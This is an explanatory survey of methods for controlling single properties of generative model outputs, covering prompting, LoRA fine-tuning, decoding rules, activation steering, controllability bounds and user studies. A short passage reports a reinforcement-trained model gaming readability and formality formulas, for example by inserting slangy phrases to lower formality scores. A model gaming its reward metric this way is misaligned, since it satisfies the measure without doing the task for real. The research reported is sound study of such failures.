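# Controlling Named Properties of Generative Model Outputs: Prompting, Fine-Tuning, Conditional Generation and Activation Steering

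## What it means to control one property of an output

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, images or other data resembling the data its developers trained it on. Controlled generation means trying to set one feature of the model's output, such as its length, its tone or the number of objects in a picture, without changing the rest. Most users try to do this by writing instructions. Developers can also retrain the model, change how it picks words, alter the numbers inside it while it runs, or design it differently from the start.

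One request is enough to compare all of these: a user gives a language model a paragraph and asks for a version that is harder to read but no more formal. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) studies requests of this kind. The model has to change reading difficulty while keeping formality the same, but difficult prose is often formal, so if the model was trained on ordinary writing, its training examples mostly combine the two.

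### How a generative model produces an output

Mathematically, a generative model is a probability distribution over possible outputs. Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026), in *Controllable AI*, write it as p(x), where x is a whole text or picture. The distribution depends on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. When a user supplies a prompt c, the model draws from the conditional distribution p(x | c), so the same prompt can give different outputs on different runs. Controlling a property means moving probability towards the outputs that have it.

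A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and builds its output one token at a time. The probability of a whole text is a product of next-token probabilities:

$$p(w_1,\dots,w_T \mid c)=\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1},c)$$

At each step the network computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. A decoding rule then picks a token and adds it to the text, and the network runs again. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surveys these rules. Greedy search always takes the most likely token. Top-k sampling draws at random from the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling draws from the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p. The temperature setting flattens or sharpens the distribution before the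 draw. None of these settings corresponds to formality or reading difficulty, which are properties of the finished text and result from hundreds of separate token choices.

The network represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers. The vector it computes for one token at one layer is an activation. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, each layer adds its output to the vector it received instead of replacing it. The result is a running sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all the layers so far, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) calls the residual stream. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. What a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it, and after the last layer a final matrix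 converts the stream into logits. This additive design makes it plausible to control a model from the inside, because a vector that an engineer adds to the stream reaches the later layers by the same route as one that an earlier layer added.

Diffusion image generators start from random noise the size of the finished picture. At each step, the network estimates the noise still present, and the update rule subtracts part of it and usually adds a little fresh noise, until a picture remains. A typical language model cannot change a token once the decoding rule has picked it, whereas a diffusion model revises the whole picture at every step. A request for four cars instead of three can therefore affect the entire picture from the first step to the last.

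The weights stay fixed during all of this. Developers set them in a long first stage of training on general data, and any later training that changes them is fine-tuning, either by imitation of example outputs or by reward for good ones. Full fine-tuning updates every weight and so yields a second model as large as the first. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper way, low-rank adaptation. It freezes each original weight matrix W and trains only a correction, the product of two thin matrices:

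$$W' = W + BA$$

If W is a d × k matrix, B is d × r and A is r × k, where the rank r is far smaller than d or k. In GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, a 12,288 × 12,288 matrix holds about 151 million numbers, while B and A at rank 4 hold 98,304 in total. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unaltered model. After training, an engineer can add BA to W, which doesn't slow the model down, and can subtract it later to recover the original. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that the method matches full fine-tuning on small and medium data sets but falls behind when the data exceed what B and A can hold. A set of examples of a single stylistic property will usually be small enough to fit.

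### A property is a measurement

Checking whether a rewrite is "harder to read" requires a way to measure reading difficulty. For control, a property is therefore a function that takes an output and returns a value. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, call this function a readout map; their examples include the length of a string, a formality score and the number of cars in an image. With several such functions, each text becomes a point in a space with one axis per property. The running request is then to move the text along the reading-difficulty axis without moving it along the formality axis.

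Chang and colleagues measure both properties with old formulas from linguistics. For reading difficulty they use the Flesch-Kincaid grade, which approximates the American school year a text suits:

$$\text{grade} = 0.39\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8\,\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

The Heylighen-Dewaele score measures formality. It adds up the percentages of nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles in a text, subtracts the percentages of pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections, adds 100 and halves the result. It is based on the idea that informal language uses more words whose meaning depends on the situation, such as "she" or "here".

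A small example shows how much these definitions matter. Suppose the source reads, "The committee met on Tuesday. It rejected the proposal. The mayor was furious." It has 13 words and 23 syllables in three sentences, which gives a grade of 7.0 and a formality score of 69. Replacing the first two full stops with semicolons raises the grade to 10.4, because the text becomes one long sentence, but leaves the formality score unchanged, because the words are the same. A more natural attempt at difficult prose would be "The rejection of the proposal by the committee on Tuesday provoked the fury of the mayor." Its grade is 9.8, about the same as the semicolon version, but its formality score is 94.

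By the two formulas, the semicolon version satisfies the request almost perfectly, although few readers would find it three school years harder than the original. A training procedure that uses either formula as its reward could well teach a model to add semicolons.

The choice of scale also matters. Chang and colleagues rescale scores so that the middle 95% of their source texts span 0 to 1, and they clip everything outside that range. For formality, the range covers raw scores from 40.4 to 69.1. All three versions of the committee paragraph are above the upper limit and score exactly 1, so the scale doesn't show the increase from 69 to 94. Only about one in forty of the source texts is above that limit, but a rewrite can always exceed it.

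Instead of a formula, an evaluation can use a trained scorer or a language model as judge. A trained scorer is a model that has learned from labelled examples to rate a property such as formality. It can pick up cues that counts of word classes miss, but its ratings also reflect its labellers' idea of what formal means. A judge is a general language model prompted to compare two versions. With either method, a poor score may be the fault of the model under test or of the scorer, an ambiguity that Chang and colleagues chose formulas to avoid. They did check their formulas against a judge, the small open model Llama-3.1-8B. The judge and the formula agreed on which of two versions was more formal for 73% of pairs. On length, where the formula is just a word count, they agreed for 84%, though the judge was asked which version was "more verbose", which is not quite the same as longer. With this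 much disagreement, two evaluations could rank the same two control methods in opposite orders without either containing a mistake.

### Where a control method can act

A control method is any way to change a property. In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) classify the common methods by the part of the computation they change. Prompting changes the input, fine-tuning changes the weights, and activation steering changes the activations while the model runs. Methods can also adjust the next-token probabilities, as Wang and colleagues describe, or be built into the architecture. Amo Alonso and Pavone argue for building control into the architecture because nearly all present methods are corrections to networks that were not designed for control.

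| Place of action | What changes | How it might serve the request |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The text or other signal the model receives | An instruction: "make this harder to read but no more formal" |
| Weights | The stored numbers, through further training | Fine-tuning on pairs of paragraphs in which only the difficulty rises |
| Activations | The vectors computed during a run | Adding a steering vector, a direction that stands for difficulty, to the residual stream |
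| Next-token probabilities | The logits, or the rule that picks from them | Favouring tokens that a second model links with difficult but informal prose |
| Architecture | The design of the network before training | A concept bottleneck: a layer with separate units for difficulty and formality, through which the output must pass |

In a language model, all five routes affect the output through the next-token probabilities or the draw from them, because the output depends on nothing else. A prompt, for example, changes the activations, which change the logits. The routes differ in how much computation lies between what one adjusts and the property one wants, and in the access they require. Anyone who can use a model can prompt it, but steering requires access to the activations, and fine-tuning requires either the weights or a provider willing to train them. A change to the weights persists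 for every later user of that copy of the model, but an instruction, a decoding rule or a steering vector lasts only while someone applies it.

Some methods fit more than one category. Prefix tuning leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a few vectors that are placed before the prompt and don't correspond to real words. Ostermann and colleagues class it as parameter-efficient fine-tuning, though it acts at the input. Conditional generation, in the narrow sense, trains a model to accept an extra input for the property, such as a code for the desired style. The weights change once, during training, and after that the user sets the property through the input each time.

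### Four demands on reliable control

Cheng and colleagues point out that work on controlled generation usually assumes three things: that some input will produce the desired value, that this holds from any starting point, and that the output follows the setting of the control. Chang and colleagues are concerned with unrequested changes, which adds a fourth assumption, that the control changes only the property it is meant to change.

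The value must be reachable, which means that some allowed input produces it from the given starting prompt. If no instruction can turn the committee paragraph into a version at grade 10 with the same formality, rewording the instruction will not help. Even when such an input exists, the user still has to find it. *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* (Vafa, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) divides the user's shortfall into two gaps, one between the best conceivable output and the best the model can produce, and one between that best producible output and the output the user obtains. A model can do well on either gap alone and still be of little use. For example, if a model could produce only one text, every user would obtain its best output, even if that text was useless to them.

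Control requires changing the requested property by the right amount. Changing it too much or too little is miscalibration, which is a common risk with ordinary language because a request like "harder to read" doesn't specify how much harder. In their prompts, Chang and colleagues define "slightly" as a change of less than a fifth of the scale and "much" as a change of more than half. Steering instead uses a number, the steering strength, which multiplies the vector before it is added to the model's activations. This allows finer adjustment, but the strength is not measured in school grades, so users have to find out by trial how a strength of 4 affects a paragraph.

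Controlling one property requires leaving everything else unchanged. Any change the user did not request is a side effect, whether it affects another property of the text, its fluency, or the model's general capability or safety behaviour. This requirement is open-ended, but in practice researchers can check only what they thought to measure. A model could meet it trivially by returning the paragraph untouched, without making the requested change. It could also reach the requested difficulty by returning a difficult paragraph about something else entirely. To rule this out, Chang and colleagues separately check that each rewrite is still a version of its source, which in effect adds another property that must stay the same.

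The result must hold across prompts. A set of values is controllable if the method can reach them from all, or nearly all, starting prompts. Amo Alonso and Pavone note that a single adversarial prompt can leave no value reachable from every prompt, so a workable standard requires success from a stated share of prompts. Because sampling is random, the same prompt also needs repeated trials, and Ostermann and colleagues count stability under both repetition and varied input as part of reliability. A method that makes the committee paragraph harder and no more formal must also work on a chapter of a Victorian novel and on an angry forum post, which start from very different levels of both properties.

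## How to measure whether a model can be controlled

Researchers can't test a control method on every starting prompt, so they must use a sample to support the claim that it works from nearly all of them. Cheng and colleagues calculate how large that sample must be. Their toolkit, GenCtrl, takes its definitions from control theory, the mathematics engineers use to keep aircraft and power grids at their intended settings. Amo Alonso and Pavone point out that engineers could control a jet engine without a complete mathematical description of it, by measuring a few quantities while it ran and correcting those. The same approach suits a language model because its outputs are much easier to measure than its workings are to understand.

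### Dialogue as a control process

A conversation starts from some text x₀, the starting prompt. The user supplies an input u₀, the model answers with x₁, the user replies with u₁, and so on:

$$x_{t+1}=\phi(x_0,u_0,x_1,u_1,\dots,x_t,u_t),\qquad y_t=h(x_t)$$

Here φ is the model together with its decoding rule, h is the readout map, and y_t is the value of the property after t turns. If a user wants the committee paragraph at a grade 10 reading level, u₀ is the request, x₁ is the first rewrite, y₁ is its grade level, and u₁ might be a complaint that the text is still too easy.

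The reachable set contains every value that some sequence of allowed inputs produces from one starting prompt:

$$\mathcal{R}(x_0,\mathcal{U},t)=\{\,y : y_t=y \text{ for some } u_0,\dots,u_{t-1}\in\mathcal{U}\,\}$$

The controllable set contains the values that belong to the reachable sets of all starting prompts:

$$\mathcal{C}_t=\bigcap_{x_0}\mathcal{R}(x_0,\mathcal{U},t)$$

Both sets depend on 𝒰, the inputs that the test allows. *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models* (Rodriguez, Miscouridou and Borovykh, 2025) found that prompting quickly becomes less effective at controlling image generators as the quality of the training data falls, while steering can often still produce the same concepts. Calling an output "unreachable" therefore means only that the allowed inputs can't produce it.

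The definitions are too strict to test literally. A model can write only countably many texts, fewer than there are numbers between 0 and 1, so most exact formality scores belong to no text. Cheng and colleagues therefore accept any output within a tolerance γ of the target and divide the scale into N bins. They ignore bins that outputs fall into with a probability below p when the inputs come from a stated distribution, such as requests for randomly chosen levels of formality. They also call a value controllable if at least a share 1 − α of starting prompts can reach it, rather than all of them.

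### How many samples a guarantee needs

Suppose that a bin turns up with probability at least p. A single sample misses it with probability at most 1 − p, and m independent samples all miss it with probability at most (1 − p)^m. With N bins, the chance of missing at least one of them is at most N(1 − p)^m. Requiring this to stay below a small number δ_R, and solving for m, gives the first bound:

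$$m \ge \max\left(N,\ \frac{\log(\delta_R/N)}{\log(1-p)}\right)$$

N appears on its own because m samples cannot fill more than m bins.

The procedure then repeats this from k randomly chosen starting prompts and keeps only the values that turned up from every one. If fewer than a share 1 − α of prompts can reach a value, its chance of surviving k rounds is below (1 − α)^k. Markov's inequality (a non-negative quantity exceeds ε with probability at most its average divided by ε) converts this into the second bound:

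$$k \ge \frac{\log(\varepsilon\,\delta_C)}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

In this formula, ε limits how much the estimate may wrongly include, and δ_C is the accepted chance of exceeding that limit. The confidence in the whole estimate is at least (1 − δ_C)(1 − δ_R)^k.

If reading difficulty is divided into ten bands (N = 10), with p = α = 0.1, ε = δ_C = 0.05 and δ_R = 0.0005, the first bound is log(0.00005)/log(0.9), just under 94, and the second is log(0.0025)/log(0.9), or 56.9. The test therefore needs 94 samples from each of 57 starting prompts, or 5,358 in total. The overall confidence is 0.95 × 0.9995^57, about 92%. δ_R has to be tiny because all 57 reachable sets must be right at once. If it were 0.05, the guaranteed confidence would drop to about 5%.

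The bounds hold for any model, as long as the property has a limited range and the samples are independent. Because they are so general, they can require more samples than necessary. In a check on Gemma3-4B, a small open language model from Google, the first bound required 104 samples when about 40 would have been enough.

If the individual reachable sets are complete, the estimated set of values that every starting prompt can reach may be too large but never too small. A value that every prompt can reach appears in all 57 reachable sets and stays in the estimate, but one that some prompts cannot reach is removed only if the sample includes one of those prompts. Adding starting prompts can therefore shrink the estimate but never enlarge it. The individual reachable sets can also be too large. A value with a 5% chance per draw falls below the threshold p = 0.1, yet 94 draws will include it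 at least once 99% of the time. The proof of the second bound ignores this excess by treating each reachable set as accurate. On a continuous scale, the procedure also adds the margin γ on both sides of every value it observes.

Cheng and colleagues claim the same one-sided error for values that only a share 1 − α of prompts can reach, but this claim is wrong. A value reachable from 95% of prompts counts as controllable at α = 0.1, but its chance of remaining in the estimate after 57 rounds is only about 5%. In their own illustration, each of four sentence lengths is reachable from three of the four starting prompts. At α = 0.25 all four lengths are controllable by definition, but the intersection over the four prompts contains none of them. A value missing from one of their estimates may therefore still be reachable from most starting prompts.

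### Formality in small language models

In their experiments, Cheng and colleagues set p at 0.05 and α at 0.1, which required 204 dialogues from each of 61 starting prompts, or 12,444 per estimate. Another model, Mistral-7B, generated the starting prompts, which were conversation openers unrelated to formality. Each opener was followed by a request for a story with a randomly chosen percentage of formality. A trained scorer rated the answer, and an automatic reply gave the requested and measured figures and indicated whether the answer was too formal or too informal. Each dialogue could last up to five turns.

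When the request contained no examples, none of the three tested models covered the whole range of formality within five turns, and all three leaned towards formal text. With five example sentences, labelled from 0% to 100% formal, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered the full range by the fifth turn, while SmolLM3-3B covered 57% of it. Examples helped Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B more than feedback did, because their first answers with examples covered more of the range than their fifth answers without. For SmolLM3-3B, feedback helped more.

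Full coverage requires only that every level of formality appear in response to some request, even if that request named a different level. Cheng and colleagues therefore report how strongly outputs correlate with requests and how far they miss on average. Qwen3-4B did best, with a median error of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its transcripts suggest that it did so by imitating the nearest labelled example. When asked for 25.65% formality, it adapted the example labelled 25%, "Wow I'm so tired", into a complaint about the weather that scored 12%. After one correction, it wrote one about the rain that scored 25.24%. Most of its "stories" were single sentences written this way, which a formality score does not penalise.

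Even with both numbers in the feedback, the answers often overshot the target, most visibly when Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B had been given examples. In one dialogue the request was for 96.31%, and Qwen3-4B's first answer scored 99.72%. Its later answers were polite orders to proceed to a designated location "at once", "immediately", "without delay" and finally "at once" again, and none scored below 99.62%. All of these answers are within the tolerance of 0.1, so they would count towards coverage even though the dialogue never reached its goal.

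Success at formality did not carry over to other tasks. Cheng and colleagues also asked for sentences with a given average word length, again with five examples. Gemma3-4B covered 61% of the range and SmolLM3-3B 18%. Qwen3-4B covered only 7% and often produced stock sentences, such as the one about the quick brown fox. When asked for an even or an odd number, SmolLM3-3B usually complied but still failed the test of controllability, because a single unsuccessful starting prompt removes a value from the intersection even if the model does well on average.

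In the Qwen3 family, from 0.6 to 14 billion weights, larger models covered more of the formality range when given no examples. Accuracy improved most between 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights and levelled off somewhere between 4 and 8 billion. Even the largest model missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for levels chosen at random. The Decoder's *Apple study reveals AI controllability is fragile and varies wildly by task* notes that the experiments left out frontier models such as GPT-5. Cheng and colleagues restrict each guarantee to the inputs, starting prompts and readout map used in its test. Their figures are therefore weak evidence of how a model a hundred times larger would perform, or even how the same model would respond to a differently worded request.

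### Object count, position and colour in image models

The image experiments started from an empty context, so they tested reachability from one starting point, not controllability from many. The prompts asked for a white background and between 0 and 20 objects of one kind, for 80 kinds of object, and a detection program counted the objects in each image. FLUX-s, the best of the four image generators, produced counts that typically had a correlation above 0.9 with the requested numbers, but its median error was 3.52 objects. Correlation measures how consistently the count rises with the request, not whether the two are equal, so a generator that always drew three cars too many would have a perfect correlation and an error of three.

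Position was harder to control. The prompts specified one of the four corners or the centre, but the generators tended to put the object in the centre whichever position was specified. FLUX-s could produce all five positions but was far from reliable at producing the one requested.

Colour saturation is the clearest case of reach without calibration. FLUX-s and SDXL, another open image generator, produced images at every level from grey to vivid, but the correlation between the requested and actual levels was below 0.1. A user who asked for 80% saturation would therefore get a more or less arbitrary level. Cheng and colleagues at one point describe saturation as not controllable, although by their own definition both generators reach the whole range.

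Each of these tests measures a single property. The same bounds can in principle cover several properties at once, but the number of bins multiplies. Four properties with ten bins each have 10,000 combinations. For all of them to count, p can be no higher than 1/10,000, and with δ_R still at 0.0005, the first bound then requires about 168,000 samples from every starting prompt. Properties that vary together occupy fewer combinations, so they require fewer samples, but Cheng and colleagues regard precise estimates of complicated sets as an open problem.

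### Splitting an error into miscalibration and side effects

Chang and colleagues avoid this cost by scoring individual requests instead of mapping everything a model can reach. They place three points in the space of properties: the source text z₀, the goal z\*, and the output ẑ. The steering error is the distance from the output to the goal:

$$E=\lVert z^*-\hat z\rVert$$

They then split the error into a part along the requested direction and a part at right angles to it. Let d be the requested direction, (z\* − z₀) divided by its length. Then

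$$\text{miscalibration}=\frac{\left|(z^*-\hat z)\cdot d\right|}{\lVert z^*-z_0\rVert},\qquad \text{side-effect share}=\frac{\left\lVert (z^*-\hat z)-\big((z^*-\hat z)\cdot d\big)\,d\right\rVert}{\lVert \hat z-z_0\rVert}$$

Miscalibration is the overshoot or undershoot relative to the change the user requested. The side-effect share, which Chang and colleagues call orthogonality, is the sideways movement relative to the total movement.

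For example, a source text is at (0.3, 0.4), where the first number is reading difficulty and the second is formality. A user asks the model to raise the difficulty to 0.7 without changing the formality, so the goal is (0.7, 0.4), but the model returns a text at (0.6, 0.6). In the original units, the user wanted to go from grade 5.8 to grade 9.9 and got grade 8.9, while the formality score rose from 52 to 58. The output is 0.1 too low in difficulty and 0.2 too high in formality, so the steering error is √(0.1² + 0.2²) = 0.22. Miscalibration is the 0.1 shortfall in difficulty divided by the requested change of 0.4, which is 0.25. The text moved a total distance of √(0.3² + 0.2²) = 0.36, and the side-effect share is the 0.2 change in formality divided by that distance, which is 0.55.

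The two components have different denominators, so they don't add up to the steering error, and the side-effect share can mislead when read alone. An output at (0.31, 0.45) hardly differs from the source, yet its share is 0.98 because nearly all of its small movement was in a direction that wasn't requested. Returning the source unchanged produces no side effects but a miscalibration of 1. A movement in a random direction has an average share of 0.64 with two properties and 0.85 with four, so shares measured over different numbers of properties are not comparable.

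The measure also covers only the properties that define the space. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), an evaluation suite for steering methods, looks for damage elsewhere, in language quality, general capability, and safety and reliability. For each metric M it subtracts the score of the altered model from that of the unaltered one:

$$\Delta M(\alpha)=M_0-M(\alpha)$$

In this formula, α is the steering strength, so one can plot how much loss each strength causes. A rewrite could have no side effects as Chang and colleagues define them and still lose fluency, which only this second kind of measure would detect.

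### The pull of reading difficulty on formality

Benchmarks built from real conversations contain mostly common requests, such as making a text longer and more formal. To include rare combinations of changes too, Chang and colleagues drew 64 source texts from news articles, Reddit posts, novels and television synopses, spread as evenly as possible across four properties (reading difficulty, formality, length and variety of vocabulary). They gave each text 32 goals, for a total of 2,048 requests. Every goal changed three of the properties and kept the fourth fixed. The prompts used "slightly" and "much" to stand for coarse steps of change. Before scoring, the researchers rounded goals and outputs to these steps so that models would not be penalized for the vague wording.

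They tested the GPT series from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini, and open models from the Llama 3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 families, all from 2025 or earlier. The median steering error of Llama-3.3-70B was 0.452, against 0.770 for outputs at random positions. GPT-4.1 did slightly better, at 0.429. Larger models were better at changing the text by the requested amount. Median miscalibration fell from 0.667 for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to 0.455 for the 70-billion-parameter version. Size reduced side effects far less. The best model on that measure, Llama-3.3-70B, had a median share of 0.718, which corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees between the requested direction of change and the actual one.

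Part of the explanation is that the models tend to change some properties together. Chang and colleagues took the requests that named reading difficulty but not formality and plotted each rewrite as an arrow from source to output. Llama-3.3-70B's arrows tended to run from easy and informal towards difficult and formal, although the requests hadn't asked for a change in formality. The median steering error was 0.404 when the prompt asked to move both properties in the same direction and 0.535 when it asked to move them in opposite directions. The largest GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3 models had the same weakness.

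The formulas do not make this link necessary, as the semicolon version of the committee paragraph showed. A small statistical check on Llama-3.1-8B suggests that the source texts do not fully explain it either. After controlling for the source and the instruction, Chang and colleagues found that the correlations among the remaining movements differed from those in the sources, and several had the opposite sign. The model seems to add associations of its own, though Chang and colleagues call this finding preliminary.

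The probe assumes that a suitable rewrite exists for every goal, but no reachability test like Cheng and colleagues' supports this assumption. All of these errors may therefore come partly from goals that no faithful rewrite could meet.

### Better prompts, more attempts, more training

Chang and colleagues first tried to reduce the error with better prompts, using Llama-3.1-8B. In different variants, they told the model to leave everything else alone, asked it to plan its edits, or listed specific edits to make. Listing edits without telling the model to leave everything else alone cut median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444, but side effects remained severe under every variant.

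Next they let the model answer each request several times and kept the answer closest to the goal, which is called best-of-N sampling. With four attempts, the 8-billion-parameter model reached a median error of 0.404 and a side-effect share of 0.673, both better than any of the much larger models managed in one attempt. This partly eases the worry about impossible goals, since even a small model can produce good rewrites, though it rarely does. Further attempts helped little, with each doubling, up to 128, lowering the median error by at most 0.031. The method also requires a formula that scores each attempt against the goal.

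Reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, aims to make those rare rewrites common. Chang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with a low-rank adapter on 3,072 requests, in a simpler space with only reading difficulty and formality. Each request named one of the two. For every prompt the model wrote 64 rewrites, and the training used the eight best and the eight worst, with a smaller steering error earning a higher reward. The test set consisted of 1,024 requests about 64 new texts. These are the averages:

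| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Steering error | Miscalibration | Side-effect share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, one attempt | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Untrained, best of 128 attempts | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Rewarded for low miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Rewarded for few side effects only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |
| Rewarded for low steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

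In a single attempt, the trained model came much closer to the goal than the untrained model did in the best of 128 attempts. Almost all of the gain came from lower miscalibration. The side-effect share rose slightly, from 0.147 to 0.160. (One sentence in the paper reports a fall to 0.121, but that figure is for best-of-128 sampling.) The starting value was low partly because the untrained model returned the source text word for word in 135 of the 1,024 cases, so it could cause no side effects there. After training, the model no longer did this. Rewarding only one of these two components made the other worse, and the model rewarded only for avoiding side effects ended up with a larger steering error than the untrained model.

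Chang and colleagues also tested the trained model on requests to change both properties, which were not part of its training. Before training, the side-effect share was 0.216 for requests that moved both properties in the same direction and 0.330 for requests that moved them in opposite directions. After training, the shares were 0.322 and 0.317. The gap closed mainly because results got worse on the easier, same-direction requests, while results on the harder, opposite-direction requests hardly improved. Chang and colleagues still interpret the closed gap as a sign that the model had learned to handle the properties separately.

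Individual rewrites show both skill and exploitation of the formulas. When asked to make one text more formal but easier to read, the trained model chose longer words and compensated by cutting the average sentence from 22.5 to 12.5 words. When asked to make a news story less formal, it added phrases like "all like super angry at this guy". The formality score fell by 17.3 points because the formula counts adverbs and interjections as informal. The added phrases also lengthened the average sentence from 23 to 33 words and raised the reading grade from 9.9 to 12.6, so the text scored as harder to read. The experiment covered one small model and two properties, so it doesn't show whether the same training would work with four.

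### What people obtain from a capable model

Best-of-N sampling has a program to compare every attempt with the goal. A person with a picture in mind has only their own judgement and a box to type in. Vafa and colleagues measure how far that gets them. Let r be the user's rating of an output, X the set of all conceivable outputs, S the set that the model can produce, and x̂ the output that the user ends up with. In symbols, the user's shortfall and its two gaps are:

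$$\max_{x\in X} r(x)-r(\hat x)=\underbrace{\max_{x\in X} r(x)-\max_{x\in S} r(x)}_{\text{producibility gap}}+\underbrace{\max_{x\in S} r(x)-r(\hat x)}_{\text{steerability gap}}$$

To isolate the second gap, they had a model generate an image, showed it to a participant, and asked the participant to recreate it by prompting the same model. The first gap is zero because the model has already produced the image. Any difference between the original and the recreation must therefore come from the interaction between the person and the model.

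The study covered ten image generators: DALL-E 2 and 3, four versions of Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5, two Flux models, Ideogram-v2-turbo and Photon-flash. 277 participants worked on 554 target images, with five attempts per image. Separate raters found 60% of the results unsatisfactory and were very satisfied with 10%. Practice within a task helped little. The fifth attempt was closer to the target than the first in 62% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Differences between models were small.

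Participants asked for roughly the right image but the model produced something else, so their descriptions were not the main obstacle. In 54% of cases, raters thought the first prompt described the target better than it described the image the model had made from it. By the fifth prompt, this had risen to 62%. Letting participants choose the random seed, the number that fixes the initial noise, made no significant difference, so random variation did not explain the mismatch either.

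A good part of what users gain by revising a prompt comes from trying many prompts and keeping the best one, rather than from learning. Vafa and colleagues gave a language model each participant's first prompt and asked for variations, without showing it the target or any of the generated images. With the same number of attempts, the best variation achieved 52% of the participants' improvement. With twenty attempts, it achieved 87%.

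A smaller study asked 62 people to recreate 118 headlines with Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Llama-3.3-70B. Each model had rewritten a news headline in a particular style, and participants had to get the same rewrite from the original. Raters were very satisfied with 17% of the results, and the last attempt was not reliably better than the first. The task was harder than ordinary use because participants could not type words that appeared only in the target headline, whereas a real user can ask for a particular word. The image results are therefore stronger evidence.

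Vafa and colleagues found that users of Stable Diffusion 1.4, an older and smaller generator, improved their images more by choosing between pictures than by rewriting prompts. After the first prompt, the system offered two variations of the current image, made by slightly altering the numbers from which the model had generated it, and the user picked one or kept the current one. Reinforcement learning on simulated users determined how large the alterations should be at each step. Among 500 participants, the final image was closer to the target than the first in 74% of cases, compared with 55% for those who revised their prompts, and the average improvement was about twice as large. For abstract tile patterns, which are hard to describe, it was about two and a half times as large.

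All of these systems are old, and nobody appears to have repeated the test on the models of 2026. The most similar recent work is *DimSteer* (2026), which gave 16 people both automatically generated style sliders and an ordinary prompt box, each using the language model Qwen3.5-4B. It measured how much effort each interface took and how much control people felt they had, but not how close they came to an output the model was known to be able to produce.

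## Prompting: how instructions act and why they are found by trial and error

In Vafa and colleagues' experiments, people usually asked for roughly the right image, but the generator produced something else. A prompt does not directly set any property of the output. The model conditions on the prompt c, and the output distribution p(x | c) reflects how similar passages continued in the training data and which responses later training rewarded. The model has to infer from an instruction such as "make this more formal" which property the user means and how much to change it, and the wording often specifies neither.

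### What "slightly more formal" leaves open

Suppose a user wants a slightly more formal version of "I can't come on Friday because I have a meeting." Here are three possible answers, with their scores on the Heylighen-Dewaele formula:

| Text | Formality score |
|---|---|
| Original: "I can't come on Friday because I have a meeting." | 45 |
| "I cannot come on Friday because I have a meeting." | 45 |
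| "I have a meeting on Friday and cannot attend." | 50 |
| "A meeting on Friday prevents my attendance." | 71 |

Most readers would accept the first rewrite, but its score doesn't change because "can't" and "cannot" both count as verbs. The second gains 5 points, which still counts as "slightly" on Chang and colleagues' scale (less than 5.7 points). The third gains 26, which is above the top of that scale. All three are consistent with the instruction. If the user meant politeness, a version that opens with "I am afraid", which would score 42, might be better than all three.

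An instruction also doesn't let the user adjust a property by a precise amount. A user who finds the third version too stiff can ask for "a little less formal", but that is a new prompt with a new distribution, and the result may not fall between the other two. Asking for a level on a numerical scale helps less than one might expect. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) tests models that rate texts. Changing the range of the rating scale moved 19.1% of texts into a different category when Qwen3.8 27B used its lowest level of reasoning, and 22.0% when it used its highest. These tests cover rating rather than writing, but a model that interprets a scale inconsistently when rating probably does so when writing too.

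Wording can also change how a model interprets the task. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, gave small open models the same pair of sentences under prompts that stressed support, contradiction or missing information, and the models' judgments changed measurably. Riasat (2026), in *When Stability Fails*, asked larger models for the top 20 genes from one table of statistics, using one prompt that stressed statistical significance and another that stressed effect size. The overlap between the two lists (shared genes divided by all genes on either list) was 0.74 for GPT-5.2, 0.08 for Gemini 3 and 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5. The prompts ask for slightly different things, so a change in the answer is not necessarily a mistake. Perfect overlap is not a sign of understanding either, since Claude's lists in a closely related ranking task shared no genes with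 the correct list.

*From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) uses the term "specification fragility" for failures like these, in which users know what they want but their prompts don't fully specify it. Prompt sensitivity is a narrower problem, in which the model behaves differently when given two prompts that mean the same thing.

### Same meaning, different results

Most research on prompt sensitivity uses questions with known answers, because a changed answer is easy to detect. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) reviews the early findings. Sclar and colleagues varied only separators, capital letters and spacing, and found that accuracy differed by up to 76 points between equivalent formats. Mizrahi and colleagues tested 20 models on 39 tasks and found that paraphrasing an instruction could change the models' ranking. In Cao and colleagues' tests, Llama-2-70B-chat scored 45 points lower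 with the worst wording than with the best. These gaps are the largest the researchers found, and the models they tested are now old.

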